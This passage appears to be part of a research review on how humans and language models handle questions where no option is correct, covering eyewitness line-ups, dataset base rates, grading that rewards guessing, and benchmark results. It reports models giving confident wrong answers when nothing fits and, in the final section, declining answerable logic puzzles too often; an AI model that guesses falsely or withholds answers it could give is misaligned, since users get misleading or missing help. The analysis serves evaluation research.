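Some researchers have found no effect on accuracy. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two such studies, although in one of them people still shifted their criterion. Davis and colleagues suggest that experimenters may miss the effect when they use photographs taken on the same day, which are easy to match. That can't be the whole explanation, because Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues used same-day photographs in their first experiment and found the effect. They also gave participants a time penalty after each error, so participants knew when they were wrong.

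### Line-ups without the culprit

Like a multiple-choice question, a police line-up offers several options, and the right response may be to reject them all. In *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model for analyzing eyewitness identification* (Winter, Menne and colleagues, 2022), people watched a video of four football hooligans attacking a rival fan, and then saw four line-ups of six photographs. Two line-ups each contained one of the hooligans, and the other two contained none. Witnesses in the first experiment were told to reject a line-up if the culprit was absent.

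Witnesses often picked someone from a line-up even when the culprit was absent. In their responses to these line-ups, witnesses who had seen the full video of about two minutes picked one of the six innocent people 46% of the time when all the photographs appeared together. They did so 71% of the time when the photographs appeared one after another and they had to say yes or no to each. Among witnesses who had seen a 13-second version of the video, the rates were 53% and 75%.

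Other studies give quite different rates. In *Improving face identification of mask-wearing individuals*, people correctly rejected only 31% of culprit-absent line-ups with unmasked faces and 25% with masked faces. But in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, children and adults did better when the target was absent than when it was present, so people don't always find "none of these" the harder response.

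Half the line-ups that Winter and colleagues used had no culprit, so rarity within the experiment can't explain the witnesses' false choices. Witnesses may have come expecting a culprit, since police seldom hold a line-up without a suspect in mind. To test the effect of expectation, Winter and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they told some witnesses that each line-up was likely to include a culprit and told others that this was unlikely. In fact, half the line-ups still included one.

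The table below gives c and d′ for each group, calculated with the usual formulas from the group's total number of responses. Rejecting the line-up counts as reporting that nothing fits.

| Photographs shown | Witnesses told that a culprit was | Chose someone when the culprit was absent | Rejected the line-up when the culprit was present | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | likely | 56% | 28% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
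| Together | unlikely | 37% | 48% | −0.14 | 0.38 |
| One by one | likely | 70% | 17% | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| One by one | unlikely | 49% | 40% | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Expecting the culprit to be present raised the criterion by 0.5 or more, with little change in sensitivity (d′). Sensitivity was poor in every group, so shifting the criterion in either direction added many errors. When the photographs appeared together, witnesses who thought the culprit was unlikely to be there correctly rejected 19 percentage points more of the culprit-absent line-ups, but also wrongly rejected 20 points more of the culprit-present line-ups.

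The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of expectation. Witnesses who were told that a culprit was unlikely were also told to choose someone only if they were very certain, while those told that a culprit was likely were encouraged to pick a face that felt familiar. Either instruction could move the criterion without changing what witnesses believed about the odds. According to earlier work that Winter and colleagues cite, witnesses also guess less after a milder warning that the culprit may or may not be present than after simply being told to pick out the culprit. But witnesses in the first experiment had a similar neutral instruction, and when they saw the photographs one by one, they chose someone about as often as those who were later told that a culprit was likely.

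Winter and colleagues also used their own model, which separates what witnesses detect from how they guess. In this model, a witness who faces a culprit-absent line-up may detect that none of the six people is the culprit, and therefore reject it. A witness who doesn't detect this may pick the suspect because that person stands out, pick someone at random, or reject the line-up without knowing whether the culprit is there. In the first three experiments, the estimated chance of detecting that the culprit was absent was 3–11%. Most correct rejections therefore came from witnesses who didn't know whether the culprit was there and didn't guess, which is closer to "I don't know" than to "none of these".

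The "likely" and "unlikely" instructions changed the estimated rate of guessing but didn't significantly change how well witnesses detected the culprit. Winter and colleagues didn't directly test whether the instructions affected how well witnesses detected the culprit's absence. They assumed no effect, and a model with that assumption fitted the data well.

In a fourth experiment, they added large birthmarks to every face in some of the culprit-absent line-ups, so that witnesses could rule out all six people at a glance. The estimated chance of detecting absence rose significantly. Yet witnesses still chose one of the marked faces in 44% of these line-ups when the photographs appeared together, compared with 51% without birthmarks, and in 58% when they appeared one by one, compared with 72% without birthmarks.

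### "None of the above" in examinations

Exams are the most direct human comparison with multiple-choice tests of models, but there is less evidence from them. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when the correct answer was "none of the above".

Students could lose marks in this way through a failure of sensitivity, even if they aren't reluctant to choose "none of the above". For example, a student may recognise Canberra as the capital of Australia when it is listed, but not know enough to rule out Sydney and Melbourne when it is missing.

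A rough calculation suggests guessing habits alone can't explain the drop. Suppose each question had four options, and students either recognised the correct answer or guessed evenly among the four. To score 61.4%, they would have to recognise the answer to about 48.5% of the questions. If they could also tell when that answer was missing, they would score at least 48.5% on the altered questions, even if they never guessed "none of the above". They scored 41.8%, so some students who would have recognised the correct answer must have chosen a wrong one when it was missing. They may not have noticed it was missing, or they may have noticed but distrusted "none of the above".

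To separate these explanations, we would also need to know how often students choose "none of the above" when it is wrong. Some students may overuse it. Tam and colleagues describe test-takers who know little about a subject, eliminate the other options and settle on "none of the above", which earns them credit without their knowing the answer. We also can't learn about the effect of rarity from the drop in scores, because the comparison changes whether "none of the above" is correct, not how often.

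### Predictions for a chooser who seldom meets a none-fits case

The search and face-matching experiments support the prediction that a chooser who learns that a correct option is nearly always available will need stronger evidence before saying that nothing fits. It should then pick a wrong option more often when nothing fits, and wrongly say "none" less often when something does.

The chooser also needs a way to learn the base rate. In face matching, people seem to learn it from feedback or from being told, and rarity often has little effect without either. A model gets such feedback in training, but merely seeing a run of answerable questions during use may not affect it in the same way.

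The line-ups show that people can give many false answers even when half the cases have no correct option. A model's poor score on a test with equal numbers of answerable and none-fits questions therefore doesn't prove that rarity in training caused it. The experiment has to change the share of none-fits cases the model learns from while keeping the test questions the same.

False answers should be especially common when an option nearly fits, because it is then harder to detect that nothing fits. Lowering the criterion for answering "none" would help least in these cases. It could add at least as many false "nones" as correct ones, as with the witnesses who thought the culprit was unlikely to be present.

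A criterion learned on one set of questions may also carry over to others that look similar. In *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016), people alternated between two searches. One had targets in 10%, 50% or 90% of displays, and the other always had targets in half. The first search influenced performance on the second when both used identical items, but not when the items were different. If models behave similarly, they should be most reluctant to say "none of these" on questions that resemble the answerable ones in their training, such as multiple-choice questions in a familiar format.

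## How rare are questions without a correct answer in model training and testing?

A model can only learn that questions without a correct answer are rare if they are rare in its training data. No one outside the leading laboratories can count them there, because the laboratories keep most of that data private. In public question sets where the count is known, their share ranges from well under 1% to about half, depending largely on whether the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers.

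### Multiple-choice tests

The writer of a standard multiple-choice question starts with a correct answer and adds wrong ones, so every question is meant to have a correct answer. Testing whether a model notices a missing answer therefore requires changing the test. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* removes the correct answer from two of every five questions.

Ordinary tests also include a few questions that have no correct answer because of mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects. The experts found 35 questions with no correct option. After weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 0.62% of all MMLU questions, or about 87, have this problem, and that 6.49% have an error of some kind. A question may lack a correct option because someone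 cut it from five options to four and dropped the right one.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, points to a similar figure. The developers audited 69,168 items from 15 sets of test questions and removed 3,634. Missing correct options accounted for 9% of the issues. If that means 9% of the removed items, it comes to about 330, or 0.5% of the total.

These accidental cases don't encourage models to answer "none of these", because the answer key still lists one of the options as correct. A model would gain the mark for choosing that false answer and lose it for rightly saying that nothing fits. On a test like MMLU, the share of questions where "none" earns credit is therefore even lower than 0.62%.

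### Questions about a text

Tests of reading comprehension ask about a given passage, and their makers have been more willing to include questions that the passage doesn't answer. SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, includes unanswerable questions that people wrote to resemble the answerable ones. These make up about a third of the training questions and about half of the test questions.

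Two other datasets, CoQA and QuAC, consist of conversations in which one person asks questions about a passage and another answers from it. About 1.3% of CoQA's questions are unanswerable, compared with about 20% of QuAC's. The most likely reason is that CoQA's questioners could read the passage, so they seldom asked about things it didn't cover, while QuAC's questioners saw little more than its topic.

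### Tool calls

*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of 60,000 examples for training models to call tools. Each example contains a request, some tools, and the correct call or calls. The number of available tools and the number of calls needed vary, but the right response always involves a call. This is partly because the quality checks only work on examples that contain a call. Liu and colleagues ran each proposed call, discarded those that failed, and had another model discard those whose results didn't serve the request.

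When Liu and colleagues trained their own models, they added 8,000 none-fits cases, which they made by taking existing examples and removing either a tool that the request needed or one of the tool's required inputs. The correct response then became an empty call or a short explanation. If they added these to all 60,000 original examples, none-fits cases made up about 12% of the training data. They said they did this because the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models call tools, tests for this ability. Including none-fits cases in a prominent test can therefore lead developers to include them in training.

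In June 2024, 240 of the 1,700 cases behind the leaderboard's overall score (14%) had no suitable tool, judging by the scores that Liu and colleagues reproduce. Scores in that category are multiples of 1/240, and the category scores add up to the overall scores if the total is 1,700.

| Question set | Share of none-fits cases | By design or by accident |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.62% (estimate) | Accident |
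| 15 sets in the *Jais 3* audit | About 0.5% | Accident |
| CoQA | About 1.3% | Design (answerers could say so) |
| QuAC | About 20% | Design (answerers could say so) |
| SQuAD 2.0, training questions | About 33% | Design |
| SQuAD 2.0, test questions | About 50% | Design |
| APIGen, public collection | None intended | Design |
| APIGen, with the added cases | About 12%, if added to the full collection | Design |
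| Berkeley leaderboard, June 2024 | 14% | Design |
| *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, with answers deleted | 40% | Design |

No one seems to have published a count of how many of the mathematics problems that developers use in reinforcement fine-tuning have no correct answer. The share is probably close to zero, because the usual method compares the model's final answer with a stored one, and a problem with no solution has no ordinary answer to store. Some of the problems may still be faulty, as some MMLU questions are.

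The larger gap in the evidence is the private training data of leading laboratories. It may include many unanswerable questions or hardly any, and we can't tell which from the public datasets. There is good evidence that cases where no option fits are rare in standard multiple-choice questions and some tool-calling data used for training, but for the most capable models this remains an assumption. Even a reliable count would not show what models learn from these cases. Finding that out requires experiments that vary the proportion of such cases in the training data.

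### Questions from real users

People usually ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, which makes them more like QuAC's questioners than like exam writers. Some of their questions will rest on a mistake. "Why did Australia make Sydney its capital?" has no correct direct answer, and the right reply is to point out that Sydney isn't the capital. In 2022, Yu, Min and colleagues reported in *CREPE* that about a quarter of the questions they examined from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations contained a false assumption.

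In Google's Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries paired with Wikipedia pages, annotators found a passage that answered the query in only about half the cases. A system that has to answer from a single retrieved page may therefore often have no correct answer available, even when one exists elsewhere.

Neither figure is an estimate for chatbots. People may go to an explanation forum because a false belief has confused them, and a chatbot can draw on more than one page. There seems to be no comparable public count of how often chatbot users ask questions with no correct answer or request something that none of the available tools can do.

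The share of questions without a correct answer could easily be several times higher in real use than in a standard exam. If it were 25%, a model that had learned a base rate of 2% would still say that nothing fits only when the evidence favored that conclusion by at least 49 to 1, although 3 to 1 would be enough.

### How the mix of questions changes a score

Suppose a model always finds the correct option when there is one but never says "none of these". It would score 98% on a test where 2% of the questions have no correct option, and 50% on a test where half of them have none. A developer who saw only the first score would have little reason to change the model.

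The mix of cases can also change which of two systems scores higher. The Berkeley scores from June 2024 include Mistral Large under two settings. When it could decide whether to call a tool, it correctly made no call in 84% of the cases without a suitable one. Forcing it to call a tool lowered that score to 0% but raised its score on the remaining cases from 66% to 75%. The table below shows the recalculated overall scores for different mixes, assuming that performance on each kind of case stays the same.

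| Share of cases with no suitable tool | Free to decline | Forced to call a tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.6% | 73.4% |
| 14% (the actual leaderboard) | 68.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 75.2% | 37.5% |

The two settings would have equal overall accuracy if no tool were suitable in about 9% of the test's cases. If the share were lower, the model would score higher when it couldn't decline. Developers who chose between the settings by overall accuracy would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how many of the test's cases had no suitable tool.

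### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The scarcity of these questions discourages models from declining to answer, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the usual way of grading does too. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and declining earns zero. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever q is above zero, even if the guess is almost certainly wrong.

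Their remedy, which also appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is to choose a confidence threshold t and tell the model about it. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score from answering becomes

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

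Suppose t is 0.75, which makes the penalty 3 points. (The 2025 version prints 2 by mistake.) A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average if it answered, so it should decline. At 80% confidence, it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, it should answer in both cases. A smaller penalty may only cancel the benefit of blind guessing. For instance, a penalty of a quarter of a point on a question with five options sets the threshold at 20%, the success rate of a random choice.

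Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the models were told to make their best guess and that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini was therefore less accurate originally because it declined to answer more often, not because it knew less.

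The same grading can discourage developers from adopting a remedy. In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the model's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer was penalized one point. The other three models also lost accuracy but improved their penalized scores.

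These experiments show what the tests reward, but not how much those rewards have shaped the models. Kalai and colleagues say that developers choose data and training methods to improve test scores. That is plausible, and the tool-calling cases that Liu and colleagues added are one example. But GPT-5-mini declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions even though right-or-wrong grading is widespread, so other influences on training can evidently outweigh such grading.

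The argument also applies more directly to "I don't know" than to "none of these". The proof assumes that declining always earns zero and that some other response is correct. On a none-fits question with an accurate answer key, "none of these" is the correct response and can earn the point. If a model assigned a 60% probability to nothing fitting and 30% to its most likely option, even right-or-wrong grading would favour "none". The grading itself discourages "none" only if the test has no such questions or the grader counts "none" as a refusal. Otherwise, "none" is unlikely to earn the point because none-fits questions are rare.

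For the same reason, a penalty doesn't necessarily make a model more willing to say "none". If a false answer and a false "none" are penalised equally, the model has a reason to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but the penalty doesn't change which of the other two responses has the higher expected score. To change that, the test's designers would have to penalise false answers more heavily than false "nones", or include more questions where nothing fits.

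### Which evaluations penalise wrong answers?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists several human exams that have penalized wrong answers or, equivalently, given partial credit for questions left blank: India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE.

They were uncommon in prominent tests of models when Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten of these in mid-2025. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know":

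- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning
- MATH and Omni-MATH, which contain mathematics problems
- IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions
- SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields

The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while the guidelines give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

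Some newer evaluations penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Like Kalai and colleagues, the company that runs the test, Artificial Analysis (2025), reasoned that grading without penalties encourages models to attempt every question. At its launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one on its difficult questions. The current net score runs from −100 to 100, with zero meaning equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic on its model Claude Opus 4.6 that uses a net score with the same threshold.

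Penalties for false answers have also begun to have a small effect on broader rankings. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index. According to a breakdown by machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the index gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to how well a model avoids false answers on it. Guessing can therefore still raise a model's score on accuracy, the more heavily weighted measure.

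## How often do models overlook that no option is correct?

Experimenters test whether a model notices a missing answer by deleting the correct option from a multiple-choice question. They may list "none of the above" as an option, say in the instructions that the model can answer "none", or give no hint. Many studies include no questions that still have their correct option, so they can't show how often a model wrongly answers "none", or whether a model that picks a wrong option is unable to recognize that nothing fits or reluctant to say so.

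Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions with and without the correct option. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary questions. It fell to 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the correct option, but only to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. On average, the models therefore answered incorrectly on 65% of the questions where no other option was right, but wrongly chose "none of the above" on at most a third of the others. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the highest ordinary score at 93.4%, got only 59.2% right when "none of the above" was the correct choice.

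*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) reports a similar experiment, which replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on university entrance questions that had never been public, so memorised answers can't explain the whole loss.

Some models scored below chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 9% of the altered MMLU questions right in English, when random guessing among four options would have got 25%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learned in training that "None of the other answers" is seldom correct. That would be an effect of rarity, but a score below chance is weak evidence of it, because a model that simply compared each option with the question would also avoid a phrase unrelated to the question's subject.

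### When the model knows the missing answer

A model that doesn't know the capital of Australia is unlikely to notice that Canberra is missing from the options, so some experimenters delete answers only from questions that the model has already answered correctly. In an early example, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model got right whatever the order of the options, then replaced the correct option with "none of the above". GPT-4o chose "none of the above" about 60% of the time, on both general and medical exam questions. Six other models chose it 12–44% of the time.

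*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* describes a similar test of newer models, which reasoned step by step before answering. The experimenters deleted the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions, told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and deducted a point for each wrong answer. Even on questions they had answered correctly in every earlier run, GPT-5 gave wrong answers 10% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 19%, and GPT-4.1-nano 46%.

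Mathematics may be one of the easier subjects for this test, because a model can work out the answer and then find that it isn't on the list. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini gave false answers to 42% of the questions it could reliably solve, compared with 13% in mathematics. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as the number of options, but Tam and colleagues found a similar pattern within MMLU. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics, where answering requires comparing the options.

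Models can overlook that no option is correct even when they removed the correct one themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to rewrite questions so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. Some of these failures may have occurred because a model left a correct option in the list by mistake.

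### How closely the wrong options fit

Models are more likely to reject every option when the options have nothing to do with the question. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that models chose "none of the above" for 93–100% of lists of randomly chosen options. When the lists instead contained the wrong options that originally accompanied the question, models chose it for 79–88% of lists in HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, but for only 7–37% of lists based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

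The same happens with pictures. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, showed models photographs of birds or dogs and asked them to choose the matching description. When the correct description was missing and the others described similar species or breeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none of the above" only 3–4% of the time. InternVL2.5-8B chose it for 18% of the birds and 34% of the dogs. Both models chose it almost every time when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, so they evidently understood the option and would use it if the evidence was strong enough.

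In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) deleted the correct answers to questions about videos. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a listed "none" option 61% of the time and GPT-4o 31%. Models were more likely to choose it on questions they had answered correctly before the deletion, which suggests that being able to answer a question helps a model detect that the correct answer is missing. Models did worse on questions about the order of events, where the wrong options were closer in meaning to the deleted answer.

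Giving the models more frames from each video raised their ordinary accuracy but made them less likely to notice a missing answer. Asking them to check each option step by step made them more likely to notice. For Qwen3-VL, it raised the share of missing answers detected from 17% to 48%, although ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 64%. Every question in the altered set lacked a correct answer, so the experiment can't show how often this checking would lead models to answer "none" when one of the options is correct.

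### Answer pooling

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* provides better evidence for separating inability from reluctance, because it reports both kinds of error for 11 text models. In its main experiment, the experimenters took five four-option questions about the same long passage from a reading test called QuALITY and put all 20 options into one list. The model had to match each question to an answer without using any option twice. This makes it harder to succeed by elimination, and it lowers the chance of guessing all five answers correctly from about one in a thousand to about one in two million.

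The experimenters then deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions from the list, and told the model to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing. The list still included the wrong options for those two questions and the correct answers to the other three. Across 300 groups of five, this left 600 questions without a correct answer in the list and 900 with one.

They also asked the same questions one at a time, with the same answers deleted. One version allowed "none" only in the instructions, and the other listed "None of these answers is correct" as an option. The models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning in all three versions.

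| Model | False answers: pooled | False answers: single question, instruction only | False answers: single question, printed none option | False "nones": pooled | False "nones": printed none option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
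| Gemma 4 26B | 67.7% | 49.7% | 33.7% | 8.4% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 57.5% | 55.3% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.0% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 1.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 93.0% | 38.0% | 3.2% | 26.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% | 57.7% | 51.5% | 5.9% | 13.6% |

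The eight Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Seven of them gave false answers to 87–100% of the pooled none-fits questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model in the test, did so for 17%. A model's ability to answer answerable questions doesn't fully account for these differences. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75% of those questions right, but their false-answer rates were 28% and 70%.

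With a printed none option, false answers were less common than with pooling in all eleven models, and false "nones" were more common in ten. But the models also went from a shared list to single questions. The instruction-only version helps to separate the two changes. For Gemma 3 27B, nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the questions one at a time. For Qwen3-8B, seeing them one at a time made hardly any difference, and false answers became less common only when "none" was one of the options.

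False answers were more common on harder subjects. When no option was correct, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a false answer in 31% of pooled cases from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 38% from GPQA (expert science questions), and 54% from a test of medical images.

Nine open-weight models that can read images gave false answers to 96–100% of the medical none-fits questions. They usually didn't know the right answer, so they could seldom have noticed that it was missing. When each ordinary question had its own five options, they got only 23–43% right, and guessing would have got 20%. The false answers therefore don't show that the models were especially reluctant to say "none" about medicine.

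### Is the problem inability or reluctance?

The usual formulas can estimate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) from the QuALITY error rates in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, which does not report these estimates itself. "Nothing fits" is the category to detect, so a positive c means that a model is biased against answering "none". The table leaves out the two Qwen3 models because they never wrongly answered "none" in the pooled test, and the formulas give no finite estimates when that error rate is zero.

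| Model | d′, pooled | c, pooled | d′, printed none option | c, printed none option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.8 | −0.1 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
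| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

In the pooled test, Gemma 3 27B is poor at telling none-fits questions from answerable ones, and it also needs a great deal of evidence before it answers "none". If 40% of questions have no correct answer and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion for an observer with Gemma's sensitivity would be about 0.7, compared with Gemma's 1.7. That observer would identify about 36% of the none-fits questions, whereas Gemma identified 8%. Removing the bias against "none" entirely would not solve the problem, because with a neutral criterion the same observer would identify 62% of the none-fits questions but wrongly answer "none" to 38% of the answerable ones.

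Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no reluctance on QuALITY. If anything, it said "none" slightly too readily, since the best criterion for its sensitivity was about 0.2. But it was mildly reluctant on four other pooled question sets (RACE, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and C-Eval), where the same calculation gives a c of 0.5–0.6. Gemma 3 27B was still much more reluctant on those sets, with a c of 1.2–1.9.

Most models had a much lower criterion when they saw questions one at a time with a printed "none" option. Their sensitivity also appears to have risen, perhaps because a missing answer is easier to notice in a short list. Some of this rise, though, may come from the formulas' assumption that both curves have equal spread.

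The models often chose an option when none was correct and rarely said "none" when one was, as we would expect if they had learned that a correct option is nearly always available. But these models differ in size, design and training, so comparing them can't show that the rarity of questions without a correct answer made them reluctant to say "none".

### Do models pick the least wrong option?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose a different explanation. A model may choose the right option because it looks better than the others, without having identified the others as wrong. When the right option is removed, the model chooses the next best.

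To test this, they turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question. On MMLU questions that Llama 3 70B had always answered correctly, it accepted 97% of the correct options but also 58% of the incorrect ones. If correct options are the signal to detect, these rates give a d′ of 1.7 and a c of −1.1. The model could tell correct options from incorrect ones fairly well, but it accepted options far too readily. With a neutral criterion, it would have judged about 80% of each kind correctly.

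A model that needs little evidence to accept an option needs a lot of evidence to conclude that none is correct. Picking the least wrong option and being reluctant to say that nothing fits are therefore not really separate explanations. The yes-or-no results suggest that the model had useful information about each option, and that it missed the absence of a correct answer at least partly because its standard for accepting an option was too low.

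Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, provide further evidence that models can distinguish a right answer from a close substitute. They gave six models definitions and asked them to choose the matching word from four options, with no way to decline. In one version, they replaced the correct word with the wrong word that best fitted the definition. Models chose this substitute 28–41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When the correct word was available, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute. The experiment doesn't show whether the models could have used this difference in preferences to say "none".

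### Wording and the implied promise of an answer

The wording of the none option can affect accuracy. When Tam and colleagues replaced "None of the above" with "Answer not found", the share of none-fits questions that Llama 8B got right fell from 32% to 13%, and GPT-4o mini's share fell from 48% to 38%. In the pooled test, by contrast, rewording the instruction that allowed "none" changed false-answer rates by less than three percentage points.

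The length of the options may also matter. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that models prefer longer options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the correct description of a bird 93% of the time when it was longer than the others, but only 27% of the time when it was shorter. "None of the above" is shorter than almost any description, so this preference could cause some of the wrong answers in their picture tests.

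Deleting the correct option can still leave a defensible answer. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about what to call an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. If "a fetus" is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They tried to exclude such questions, but some answers counted as wrong in these studies may still be the result of flawed questions.

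A multiple-choice question also implies that one of its options is correct. When Wang, Lin and colleagues gave models no hint that the answer might be missing, the models said it was missing in at most 2.4% of cases. They may have noticed more often than that, because the prompt told them to select from the options, and a model following that instruction would pick one even if it thought they were all wrong.

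*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* shows that models gave fewer false answers when the instructions warned that there might be no valid option. When the instructions stated the penalty for false answers but didn't include this warning, Gemini 3.0 Flash gave false answers to 31% of the questions it could reliably solve. With the warning, the rate fell to 9%. For GPT-5-mini it fell from 24% to 13%, and the other four models in the comparison also improved. The models knew the same mathematics in both cases, so ignorance can't explain the additional false answers. The warning may have led them to require less evidence before saying that nothing fits, or to check the options more carefully.

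Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini gave false answers to about 13% of the questions whether the penalty for each one was half a point, one point, or two. But a correct answer earned four points, so even with the largest penalty it made sense to choose an option with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A much heavier penalty would better test whether models take the penalty into account.

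### When models decline too often

Models can also be too ready to decline to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic puzzles and asked whether each conclusion was true or false. Every puzzle had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy dropped from 62% to 23%.

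The models then answered the abandoned puzzles again without the "Unknown" option, and got about 66% right. Guessing between "true" and "false" would get half right, so we would expect a score of 66% if the models knew the answers to about a third of the puzzles and guessed the rest. They gave up many correct answers, but they also had good reason to be unsure about many of the puzzles. Ling and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that the models could solve these puzzles and declined because of a bias.

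When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", models chose that word almost as often as "Unknown", which is harder to explain as genuine uncertainty. One model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models seem to have treated any third option as a way of saying the puzzle had no definite answer. They could judge to some extent whether this was true, since they chose "Unknown" much more often for puzzles where it was correct.

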